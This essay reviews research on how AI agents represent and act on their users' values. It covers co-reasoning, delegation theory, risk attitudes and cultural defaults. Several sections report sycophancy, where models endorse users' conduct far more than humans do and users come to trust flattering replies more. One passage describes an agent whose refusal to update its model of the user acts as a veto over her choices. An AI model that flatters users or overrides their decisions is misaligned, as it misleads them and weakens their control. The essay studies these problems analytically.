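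An adviser that accepts every revision to a person's values "chases the horizon" and may approve a change that is only an excuse. If it "drops anchor" and keeps the original values, it may hold the person to an ambition they have outgrown. Lang calls the difficulty of choosing between these approaches the Anchoring Problem. He thinks the adviser should side by default with the values a person endorses on reflection, but he allows exceptions. For example, Huckleberry Finn believes he is doing wrong when he helps Jim escape from slavery, and an adviser that held him to his considered principles would have told him to turn Jim in.

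Lang's remedy is "co-reasoning", a continuing conversation in which the adviser and the user must both give reasons. The adviser might ask the daughter whether she ever wanted weekly visits, how she felt when it suggested the train, and what has changed. A sudden, large and poorly explained change calls for more questions than a small one with an obvious cause. If the answers don't settle the matter, the adviser leaves its models as they are and waits for more evidence.

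This is a sensible way to have the conversation, and it would catch errors that an accuracy score misses. But one of Lang's diagnostic signs seems unreliable. He treats a person's feeling of having betrayed their integrity as evidence that they still hold the old value. In a region that expects children to look after their parents, the daughter might feel guilty about breaking an expectation she has never accepted.

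### Co-reasoning when the agent acts

Lang designed co-reasoning for advisers, and he argues that the decisions people make in pursuit of their aspirations "cannot be delegated". An agent that books, buys and cancels is built to make decisions that users delegate to it, so co-reasoning doesn't transfer easily to such an agent.

Waiting for more evidence is harmless when the adviser only talks. But the daughter's agent must either buy the Sunday ticket or not, and either choice acts on one interpretation of what she values. Lang also says the adviser should hold users to account by declining to revise its models without good reasons, and never by vetoing what they do. But if an agent that controls her bookings won't accept that she has changed her mind and keeps buying tickets, its refusal to revise its model has the same effect as a veto.

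Part of the remedy can still work if the agent treats acting on a request and revising the profile as separate steps. When the daughter says to cancel the train, the agent cancels it, marks "wants weekly visits" as uncertain, and asks her about it later, perhaps once a season, when she has time to think. It could save the fuller conversation for changes that would affect many later decisions or be hard to reverse, such as giving up her father's flat. Alice remains a hard case because she asked the agent in advance to refuse her. When she did, the agent could at least have asked how she would be able to cancel the arrangement, for instance by confirming the request a day later.

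### Flattery and the people who receive it

Co-reasoning also requires an agent that will disagree with its user, but language models tend to agree too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 11,587 questions and statements. On general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed what the person was doing 39% of the time. The models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher, according to a chart reproduced by the news site The Decoder. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer's conduct in 51% of cases. These rates exclude responses that neither endorsed nor rejected the person's conduct.

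Cheng's team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them at fault, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in eight rounds of live chat. The flattering model in that chat endorsed people about as often as leading commercial systems did.

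| Compared with the critical reply | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. Telling participants that an AI wrote the reply did not significantly change these effects. Participants also rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the model more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A developer who trains on user ratings could therefore make the problem worse without noticing.

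The main weakness is that the experiments compared only approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and all but one group then talked with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after the chat. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82.3% had expected people to move further apart.

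A version told to be more flattering reduced this effect, but it still did not push people further apart than no chat did. Participants also found it less useful and enjoyed it less, so demand for flattery may have a limit. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people discount the flattery they expect and learn from the rest. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved participants' accuracy.

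This is good evidence against flattering advice generally making people more extreme, but weaker evidence that the advice leaves their values unchanged. There is no correct amount to give a stranger, and an AI that makes the choices of generous and selfish people more alike has influenced both groups. The experiment also covered only single decisions, while an agent may influence the same person for years. The effect may also differ in a family quarrel, where the user has a reputation to defend.

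### Does memory make models agree more?

Personalisation seems to add to the problem in most models, though by very different amounts. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students in the US and asked models for personal advice with and without this history. A memory profile summarising the conversations raised excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

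Two of the models also explained political topics. Their explanations reflected a participant's views more strongly only when the model had inferred those views accurately. Better preference tracking could therefore increase this mirroring.

Models are sometimes right to agree with users, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to count only undeserved agreement. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, labelled whether each claim deserved correction, and measured how often models failed to object when they should have. Adding a profile of the user just before the message raised that rate by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the extra text alone did not explain the increase.

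The models gave in most often to users who signalled that they didn't want disagreement. Without any profile, the rate was 34.2% for those users and 14.0% for the most open users. Co-reasoning would therefore tend to fail with the people who most need somebody to question them.

Carroll and colleagues suggested that ordinary post-training encourages flattery because raters judge answers after reading them. Bhattacharjee's team found only a weak version of this effect in three sets of human ratings. People preferred the more agreeable answer slightly more often, but frequently because agreement was appropriate. Automated judges may also encourage flattery. When the researchers had an AI write marking criteria for "social harmony", the criteria rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. A small model trained on those criteria agreed inappropriately 3.97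 points more often than one trained on the opposite criteria. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, so the figure doesn't apply to values in general, but it suggests that a developer who wants an agent to respect a culture of politeness could get one that won't correct its user.

Agents with memory can also confirm things the user never told them, and *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalisation, includes such cases. If the daughter asks, "Didn't I say I'd take him in?", an agent that wrongly says yes supplies evidence for a value she may not hold. The variation between models is encouraging because it suggests that developers can avoid much of this. But all these studies measured only what models wrote, and an agent that agrees too readily may also act on that agreement, for example by spending the money.

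### When influence becomes objectionable

People have always shaped one another's preferences. Lang observes that advertisers, political campaigns, friends and family constantly nudge us, and that there is rarely a neutral way to present information. Carroll and colleagues give the examples of teachers and therapists, whose job is partly to change people. An adviser that never influenced anyone would be useless, so influence cannot be objectionable in itself.

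Unambiguous desirability is too strict as a general rule, since it would exclude the physiotherapist, but it works well as a warning. If some version of the user would object to a change, the agent should ask before promoting it. Lang puts more weight on consent and oversight, and would have agents influence people as little as possible unless those people choose otherwise. He also thinks the risk is greater for someone who consults the system constantly, or who is isolated and so has few people to compare it with.

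The most useful tests are probably whether the user can notice the influence and undo it, and whether it serves her or someone else. People can usually recognise an advert, and competitors can answer it. A sister who thinks the daughter should do more for their father has to say so, and the daughter can argue back. The agent in the three-month example selects the options, then counts her choices as evidence of what she wants. It never presents an argument she could reject. If the developer earned a commission on paid carers, a similar loop could steer her towards them instead, and she would find it just as hard to spot.

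Lang expects many separate personal assistants to be safer than one central system that nudges everybody, but that depends on how separate the assistants are. Agents from one company may share a model and a set of defaults, so the loop could start from the same 70% in every household in the region. The daughter may be glad of the extra time with her father, but she could still reasonably object that it began with a guess about other people's families and that nobody told her.

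## How closely must an agent's values match its user's before it is wise to delegate?

An agent that nudges the daughter towards a norm she never accepted could still be worth using. People hire financial advisers whose fees they resent and see doctors who spend too little time with them, because these experts know things they don't. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) start from cases like these and ask how far an agent's values can differ from its user's before the user should stop delegating to it.

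The economist Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's, as *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) recounts. But Herrmann's team note that such models assume the principal knows how biased the agent is, and the user of an AI agent rarely does.

### Accuracy, values and reach

In this framework, the user is uncertain about how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and what options are open to it (its "reach"). An agent that negotiates bills all day may obtain offers she would never see, but it may also get into disputes she would never have had.

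The framework assumes that the user and the agent both maximise expected utility. They give each outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), weight that number by the outcome's probability, and choose the option with the highest total. The framework also assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values. Herrmann and colleagues concede that real AI systems rarely behave like this, but they treat it as a best case. If broad delegation is hard to justify for such an orderly agent, it should be even harder to justify for an opaque one. This argument supports their pessimistic result, but it gives less support to their optimistic ones, since a real agent may fail where an orderly one would succeed.

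### Delegating every decision

Universal delegation means being willing to hand over any decision at all. In symbols, for every set of options A and every option a in it,

E[u(the agent's choice from A)] ≥ E[u(a)]

where u is the user's utility and E is what she expects on average. If the agent shares her values, this holds only if she trusts its beliefs completely. Whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she must expect at least t too.

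Theorem 3.4 covers agents whose values may differ from hers. Let K stand for the agent's profile, which is everything it believes and values, and let v be its utility function under that profile. Universal delegation is rational if and only if, for every profile the agent might have and any two options a and b,

if E_user[u(a) | K] > E_user[u(b) | K], then E_agent[v(a)] > E_agent[v(b)]

In words, if the user learned exactly what the agent believes and values, she would share all its preferences between options. She doesn't have to agree with it beforehand, so the agent can know far more than she does. But its values can't differ from hers in any way that would reverse a choice.

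To see why, suppose there is one profile under which she would prefer home help for her father and the agent would choose a care residence. Now imagine two contracts that have identical results if the agent has any other profile. If it has this one, the first contract provides home help and the second a care residence. The agent knows its own profile, so it picks the second contract, and she does worse than if she had picked the first herself. One such pair is enough to rule out universal delegation. In the other direction, an agent that agrees with her under every profile always picks something she would be content with if she knew its profile, so she can't expect to lose by delegating. (A further assumption, about how the agent breaks ties, deals with cases where it is indifferent.)

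If the user were sure of the agent's profile, the proof would need only the ordinary choice between home help and a residence. Otherwise, it needs contracts whose terms depend on that profile, which no care agency sells. The theorem therefore shows that an agent with different values will fail on some conceivable decision, but not how often she would face one.

### Delegating one kind of decision

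Limited delegation is much easier to justify. In an example from the same paper, a user who thinks rain is 50% likely will be offered a bet that wins 1 − x if it rains and loses x if it doesn't, but she doesn't yet know x. Her agent is underconfident. She knows that it puts the chance of rain at 60% whenever rain is coming and at 40% whenever it isn't. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent bets only when rain is coming, which is better than she could do alone. For higher or lower values of x, it does what she would have done.

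She should therefore let the agent handle these bets, even though she would disagree with it about some of them. If x were 0.9 and she learned that the agent's estimate was 60%, she would know that rain was coming and want the bet, while the agent would refuse it. Differences in values work the same way. For example, an agent that cares too little about family closeness does no harm when it buys printer ink.

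Users usually hand over decisions before they know what those decisions will be, so Herrmann and colleagues also propose a weaker test, under which delegating is wise if the user expects to do better on average. In one example, Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut. If she always opens it, she gains 2 on average. She could instead hire Bob, who can rule out one of the wrong amounts before he chooses. If he shared her values, his choices would earn her 2.33 on average. But he gets either 4 more than she does from opening a box or 3 less, with equal probability, and this bias reduces her average to 1.92, so she should open the boxes herself. If Bob also had access to boxes that held only gains, hiring him might be better despite the bias.

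### A fifth of the tasks

Suppose that a right choice is worth 10 to a user and a wrong one 0. She chooses correctly 60% of the time, and the effort of choosing subtracts 1, so she expects 5 from each task. Her agent chooses correctly 90% of the time on the four-fifths of tasks where no regional norm matters. On the other fifth, it follows a norm she rejects, and the result is worth 2 to her.

| What she does | Calculation | Average per task |
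|---|---|---|
| Decides everything herself | 0.6 × 10 − 1 | 5.00 |
| Delegates everything | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 | 7.60 |
| Keeps only the tasks where the norm matters | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 | 8.20 |
| Keeps a fifth of tasks at random | 0.8 × 7.6 + 0.2 × 5 | 7.08 |

This agent falls far short of the standard in Theorem 3.4, but the user is still much better off delegating everything to it than delegating nothing. She would do better still to keep the fifth of her tasks in which the agent follows a norm she rejects, but only if she can identify them. If she can't, any task she takes back is probably one the agent would have done well, so her best option is to delegate everything, knowing that the agent will sometimes follow that norm. Her continued use of the agent would not be evidence that she accepts the norm.

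Sorting the tasks perfectly would raise her average by 0.6, but relying on an imperfect warning could lower it. Suppose the agent flags tasks where a norm might matter, and she takes over every flagged task. If the agent catches 80% of the norm tasks and wrongly flags 10% of the others, her average rises to 7.76. If it wrongly flags 20% of the others, her average falls to 7.44, and she would do better to ignore the flags. She should take over a flagged task only if the chance that a norm matters is above four in seven.

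These answers also depend on how bad the norm's results are. If the other numbers stay the same, delegating everything stops being worthwhile when the norm tasks average below −11. A badly chosen phone contract wouldn't be nearly that bad, but giving up her father's flat might be.

She may also not realise that her tasks need sorting. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), people made decisions involving risk, patience and generosity, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose for a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. Participants also tended to predict that the model would choose as they had, and those with more experience of AI were no more accurate. A user who makes this mistake would expect 9 from every task and see no reason to keep any. In the paper's model of delegation,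 people with unusual preferences can end up better off because they are less likely to delegate by mistake.

A user who suspects that the agent is working against her can limit how many cases it affects. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a designer who uses an AI's predictions to decide which patients to treat and doesn't know whether the AI is trustworthy. If only a quarter of patients need treatment, and the designer gives the AI just enough information to single out 1% of them, a hostile AI can cause at most that 1% to be treated wrongly. But an honest AI can then help only the same few patients. An agent that follows an unwelcome norm is a much milder problem than a hostile one, so this limit would usually be too cautious for everyday chores.

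### Agents that are too bold or too cautious

Two people can agree on how good each outcome is and how likely it is, and still choose differently. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. The fashionable restaurant takes no reservations, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table. Nate goes there anyway, while Kate books the mediocre one. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds couldn't choose well for both of them.

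An agent that takes more risks than its user would exposes her to losses she would have given up some gains to avoid. For example, it might hire one excellent carer for her father instead of an agency that always sends somebody, leaving him alone when the carer falls ill. Excessive caution is harder to notice because the user doesn't see the gains she missed. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce hypothetical figures from the broker Charles Schwab, in which $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grows to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio and $892,028 in an aggressive one. The aggressive portfolio's maximum loss was 44.4%, compared with 14.0% for the conservative one.

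If an adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and wins, it is not obvious whether he has wronged her. She has lost nothing she valued if her caution was only a way of securing money for retirement, but she has if she also cares about not having her savings put at risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues connect these views to two designs. A "proxy agent" copies its user's attitude to risk, while an "off-the-shelf tool" uses one set by experts, perhaps with a menu for the user to choose from. An agent that writes to people in the daughter's name should probably be a proxy, but a tool might be enough for choosing her insurance.

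Current models differ in whether they adjust to the person they serve. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered nine models a choice between a guaranteed number of tokens and an even-odds gamble worth 10 tokens on average. A risk-neutral model would score about 9.5 on their measure, and lower scores mean more caution. When choosing for a human, Claude Opus 5 scored 7.98 and Kimi K3 scored 7.76, and both took more risks when choosing for themselves. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, did not meaningfully distinguish between choosing for a human, another AI and themselves.

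Opus 5 also gave up about 5% of a gamble's average value to avoid risk when that value was $10, and about 15% when it was $10 million. Someone who tests an agent on groceries before trusting it with a pension may therefore not learn how it will treat large sums.

Developers can train a chosen attitude to risk into a model. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this with a small Llama model, and its investment choices then closely matched the targets. Telling a model to be cautious is less precise. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested such instructions in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is best whatever one's attitude to risk. Telling models to be risk-averse increased their underbidding by about three-quarters.

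### Limits on permitted risk

Developers also have to decide which attitudes to risk their agents may adopt. Some seem plainly reckless, such as those of a driver who wants his car to go 30 miles an hour over the limit, or an investor who wants to put all his money into lottery tickets. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers share responsibility for what their agents do, and so have reason to refuse to allow such attitudes. The main objection is that refusing would be paternalistic, since adults may take chances with their own money. The paper's comparison with human advisers suggests a compromise. An adviser can refuse to help a client put all his savings into cryptocurrency, though he can't stop the client from doing it himself.

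The philosopher Lara Buchak would have an agent err on the side of caution when it doesn't know its user's attitude to risk. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), she draws on the principle that anyone choosing for another person should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, unless they know that the person's attitude is different. In her example, the driver of a carpool may fix the seatbelts without asking, even if this makes everyone late, but needs the passengers' permission to drive with broken ones. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this principle treats exposing someone to a loss as worse than depriving them of a gain, which already assumes a strong aversion to risk. Their objection is convincing for small, repeated choices, but less so for a choice that would make the father lose his home.

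The right limit also depends on whom the agent represents. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) contrasts an individual user's view with that of someone who considers all the agents' choices together. Many people would refuse a single coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750 but accept a hundred of them, because the average gain is $125 a toss and the chance of ending up behind is only about 7%. A developer whose agent accepts one toss for each of a million users is almost certain to make them richer in total. But about half a million of them would lose $750 each and receive none of the winners' money.

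### Hidden reasoning, shared errors and other people

Theorem 3.4 depends on what the user would think if she knew the agent's beliefs and values, but she has no reliable way to learn those of a real model. Mikaelson and colleagues examined models' explanations for their choices and warned that these may not be the real reasons. A model may not even have a fixed set of values. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a clearly inferior third investment changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. The models' rankings were fairly stable, so the effect probably matters most when the options are close.

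People don't fit the assumptions either. Most would take a guaranteed $1 million over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities to these sums makes both choices maximise expected utility, so an agent that maximises it would have to overrule such a user on at least one of them.

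The framework also considers one user at a time. If a thousand people choose care agencies for themselves, their mistakes will partly cancel out, but a thousand copies of one agent may all make the same mistake. In a foraging game described in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), 100 agents running on the same Llama model varied about half as much as human players in their attitudes to risk. Even if each user is right to delegate, their agents could all choose the same care agency and overwhelm it.

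The utility in all these formulas is the user's own. Her father's interests count only as far as she cares about them, so an agent that matched her values perfectly could still serve him badly.

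## What values does an agent act on when its user has said nothing?

In the last worked example, we assumed that the agent followed an unwelcome norm on a fifth of its user's tasks. To replace that assumption with evidence, researchers have to give an agent a task without any hint of what matters to the user, and see which considerations decide the result.

### Everyday tasks

In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues wrote 30 small tasks of the kind people give an assistant, such as choosing a flight or tidying up an email. They ran each task 100 times on each of six models and gave the same tasks to 100 people in the United States. All six models differed significantly from the people on 21 of the 30 tasks, and at least some models differed from one another on 27.

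| Task | What people did | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a fruit basket from a farmers' market for $50 or a chain store for $45 | 76% chose the market | Claude 3.5 Sonnet always chose the market, and the other five did so at most 5% of the time |
| Add a tip to a restaurant bill | Tipped 19.1% on average | Averages ran from 9.0% (GPT-3.5) to 18.9% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Split ten students into two study groups, given their maths scores | The groups' average scores differed by 6.2 points | GPT-4o's groups differed by 4.6 points, and the other five models' by 17.2 to 28.0 |
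| Buy batteries for $15 from a shop that protects customers' data or $12.50 from one that sells it | 70% paid more | All six always paid more |

A consistent set of values is hard to find in these choices. Five of the models almost never paid 11% more for fruit from a farmers' market, but they always paid 20% more for batteries from the shop that protects data, so testing them only on fruit would have made them seem thrifty.

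The study groups have more serious consequences than the fruit. Five models usually put the strongest students together, while GPT-4o and most people mixed them. Teachers and parents disagree about which approach is better, and a teacher who asks an agent for two groups of five may not realise that it has chosen one for her.

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current agent will do. The differences between versions will probably stay relevant for longer. Llama 2 never chose the flight with the lowest emissions, which was more expensive, while Llama 3.1 chose it about half the time. If a developer replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, the agent's users would start paying extra for cleaner flights they hadn't asked for.

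The people did not agree much with one another either. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, their agreement scored 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the models had no single human answer to match. Arunasalam's team sensibly conclude that reproducing the mix of people's choices would not help. If 60% of shoppers buy the greener product, an agent should find out whether its own user is one of them, rather than buy it 60% of the time.

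In April 2025 the team reran the tipping task and named a country in the prompt. Naming the United States raised the tips slightly, though they stayed below the customary 20%, and naming Denmark or Japan lowered them slightly. People in Japan consider it rude to tip at all, so an agent that leaves a somewhat smaller tip there is still following the American custom.

### Agents on a shopping site

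Those models only wrote answers, but *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) recorded what agents did on working replicas of six websites, including Amazon, Yelp and Airbnb. The 14 tasks included buying milk, renting a car and finding a family home near Chicago. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's Operator. In most runs, the instructions described an invented user, Sarah, who held one of 12 values or preferences. In the baseline runs, the instructions described only the task.

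Without guidance, the agents leaned towards frugality and conformity. The headphones they bought were on average at the 9th percentile of available prices, and the milk at the 28th. The shoes cost $44.26 on average, compared with a site average of $50.09. When price didn't clearly favour one product, the agents relied on star ratings and bestseller badges, and one justified its purchase with the remark "this product looks fine and has ratings".

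This is weak evidence for a general rule. Only 55 baseline runs reached the final page, about one for each combination of task and agent, and the price figures come from three shopping tasks. The agents may have been quick rather than frugal. They took fewer steps in the baseline than when they had a value to follow, and discount badges and similar promotions also shortened the search. GPT-4o completed value-guided tasks in an average of 5.9 steps on pages without promotions and 2.6 on pages with them.

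In the headphones task, agents told to be frugal consistently bought the first pair with a discount badge, even when a comparable pair without one cost less. A shopper trying to save money would have kept looking. Much of the agents' apparent thrift was probably a tendency to stop at the first choice that was easy to justify.

If so, the shop has considerable power over the default. A care agency could determine who looks after the daughter's father by labeling its own listing "most popular", even though neither she nor the developer chose popularity as the criterion.

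### Whose customs?

Thrift and following the crowd exist everywhere, so those defaults don't reflect a particular region's values. Other defaults do, and the region can be smaller than a country. When Arunasalam's team asked for the grammar to be checked in a babysitter note containing Pittsburgh words such as "yinz", people kept the dialect 76% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro never kept it.

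To compare whole countries, researchers usually give models a questionnaire that people in many countries have already answered. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, used one by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Its 24 questions, on matters such as job security, free time and national pride, produce six scores for a population. The score for individualism, for example, is

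35(m₄ − m₁) + 35(m₉ − m₆) + C

where m₄ is the average answer to question 4, and so on, and C is a constant that centres the scale. To measure how far a model is from a country, Luther and Brown take the gap between them on each of the six scores and add the gaps together.

Eight models each completed the questionnaire 50 times, and their results were compared with those of China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. Five models were closest to the United States. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the smallest total gap, at 52 points, followed by GPT-5 (87), DeepSeek-V3 (97), GPT-4.1 (108) and Claude Opus 4 (114). Mistral Large, a French model, was not close to any of the six countries.

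Of the six countries in the study, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 came out closest to Iran. It seems unlikely that Meta built a model with Iranian values, and doubting that result is a reason to be a little less sure of the results that placed models closest to the United States. Those models might be even closer to Canada or the Netherlands, which the study did not include.

Other kinds of tests find a weaker American lean, or none. *DiSCo* (2026) measured which of 12 cultures six newer models favoured when the prompt contained nothing about the user. The United Kingdom received 18.2% of the selections and the United States 17.0%, each about twice what an even split would give. Nearly two-thirds of the selections still went to the other ten cultures.

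*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) counts how often a model changes its answer when the user adds "I am from" and a country. If naming a country changes little, the model's default was probably already close to that country. The United States was not the closest country for any model, and naming it changed the answers of Qwen-32B and Gemma-31B more than naming any other country did. The margins of error are wide, and a model whose default was fairly American would also produce this result if it had an exaggerated picture of Americans.

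### Advice about family and work

The evidence most relevant to the daughter and her father concerns advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including ones about arranged marriage, duty to parents and whether to challenge a manager. The prompts covered ten countries and seven languages, and most named the user's country. Two other models scored each of the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Jeripity Venkata compared these scores with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs.

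On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, but for Japan the advice was 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey. The gap also varied widely by subject. The models leaned furthest towards individualism on women's careers after marriage, by 1.85 points, and were slightly more deferential than the survey predicted on whether to challenge a manager.

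The size of these gaps depends on a loose comparison. The survey has no question about arranged marriage, so the study used attitudes to divorce instead. For a dilemma about mental health, it used the importance of religion. On this scale Japan is the most individualist of the ten countries, ahead of the United States. Jeripity Venkata thinks the models reproduce an outdated stereotype of the Japanese. Another possibility is that questions about divorce, religion and obedience measure how secular a country is.

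Even identical advice for everyone would produce gaps of this kind. Compared with local views, it would look most individualist in Nigeria, which has the lowest survey score, and least individualist in Japan, which has the highest. The safest reading is that the advice varied less from country to country than people's views do. People in the daughter's region expect children to take in a parent, so if she tells the agent nothing about her values, its default might well be further from the local norm than she is. But the agent can't tell from her address whether she shares that norm.

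### Are Chinese models different?

A model's values can differ from those of the country that built it. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), a companion study by Luther and Brown, gave Hofstede's questionnaire to two DeepSeek models and four from OpenAI. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) The study tested the models in English and in Chinese, with and without an instruction to answer as an American or a Chinese person. Both DeepSeek models gave answers closer to those of the United States than to those of China in all six combinations of language and instruction. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports the same tendency.

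Kan, He and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*. In their audit, Western models consistently put individualist ideas such as autonomy first, while Chinese models favoured ideas about relationships, such as harmony.

Much of this conflict may come from the choice of comparison. Kan's team compared models with other models, while Luther and Brown compared models with people, so both findings can be true. Suppose that Americans score 80 for individualism and Chinese people 20, and that a Western model scores 85 and a Chinese model 60. Kan's team would report that the Chinese model is much less individualist than the Western one. Luther and Brown would report that the Chinese model is closer to Americans, who are 20 points away, than to Chinese people, who are 40 points away.

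The questions differ too. To get the DeepSeek models to respond, Luther and Brown changed "Do you feel" to "Does the average person feel". Answers to the reworded questions reflect how a model represents people in general, which may have little to do with the considerations it prioritizes when giving advice.

Chinese models also differ from one another. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) tested two of them in Chinese and found that together they closely reflected Chinese values. But DeepSeek on its own departed from those values, scoring higher on indulgence than any other model tested. The paper suggests that DeepSeek's developer may have had international users in mind. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), the Chinese model ERNIE 4.5 was more likely than its American counterpart to treat a big smile as ideal,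 which reverses the usual finding about Chinese and American people. A study that uses ERNIE to represent China could therefore reach a different conclusion from one that uses DeepSeek.

The human sample can also mislead. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* criticises a 2024 study that found American models individualist and Chinese ones collectivist. That study compared the models with a single group of 30 Chinese university students and used them as a stand-in for Westerners.

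The country a model matches best can also depend on whether a study compares the model with national averages or with individual people. Suppose that in one country nine people in ten answer 2 on a five-point scale and the tenth answers 3, while in another country the answers are spread evenly from 1 to 5. A model that always answers 3 matches the second country's average exactly. But its average gap from each person's answer is 0.9 points in the first country and 1.2 in the second, so a study that compares it with individuals will match it to the first.

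Something like this seems to have happened in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). Among the populations tested, China was the closest match for both Bielik, a Polish model, and Google's Gemma 3. The paper attributes this to the shape of the survey data rather than to Chinese values in either model, because American and Slovak answers were more spread out and so harder for any model to reproduce.

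### Where the defaults come from

Researchers can see when a default appears by comparing a finished model with its "base" version, which has been through pretraining (learning from text) but not post-training.

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, wrote 1,320 questions such as "What values shape family life?" and translated them into 24 languages. The questions named no place, and the researchers told the model to choose one. In 43% to 78% of their answers, eight finished models chose a country where the question's language is official. Among the other countries, five models chose Japan most often, two chose the United States most often, and one chose both equally often.

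They then put the questions in English to base and finished versions of the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models, and scored how evenly each spread its answers across countries, with 1 being perfectly even. In seven of eight pairs, the finished model scored lower than the base model. Mistral's score, for example, fell from 0.81 to 0.63. The finished models often named more countries, but they repeated the United States and Japan much more.

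The developer of the OLMo models has released versions from several stages of training, so the models can be compared from one stage to the next. Most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example answers. One OLMo model fell from 0.84 to 0.63 at that stage and ended at 0.64 after the rest of its training.

Pretraining still matters, since across the 24 languages, the models named a wider range of countries in languages with more text on the web. A preference for Japan in this test is also not the same as a preference for Japanese norms. Someone asked to describe family life anywhere in the world might pick Japan as a good example, and then book a care home as an American would. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did not test what effect the preference has in practical tasks.

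In a second comparison of base and finished models, *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven pairs of models from the United States, France and China. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked which had acted less justifiably, so that a model would not appear biased towards a country just because it favoured the one named first.

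Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was roughly neutral about China, although it had been trained mostly on Chinese text. Afterwards, the odds that it favoured China were about 18 to 1. During post-training, all three models from Western developers shifted against China, and three of the four from Chinese developers shifted towards it.

The Qwen result is striking, but the evidence for a general pattern is weaker. If each model had moved at random, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur one time in eight. Only Qwen clearly favored China after post-training, and all the models were small. One base model, GLM 4, already had strong leanings, possibly because its developer had trained it on some instructions. Bladon and Bent also accept that base models might have biases that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal, in which case post-training could be exposing a bias rather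 than creating it.

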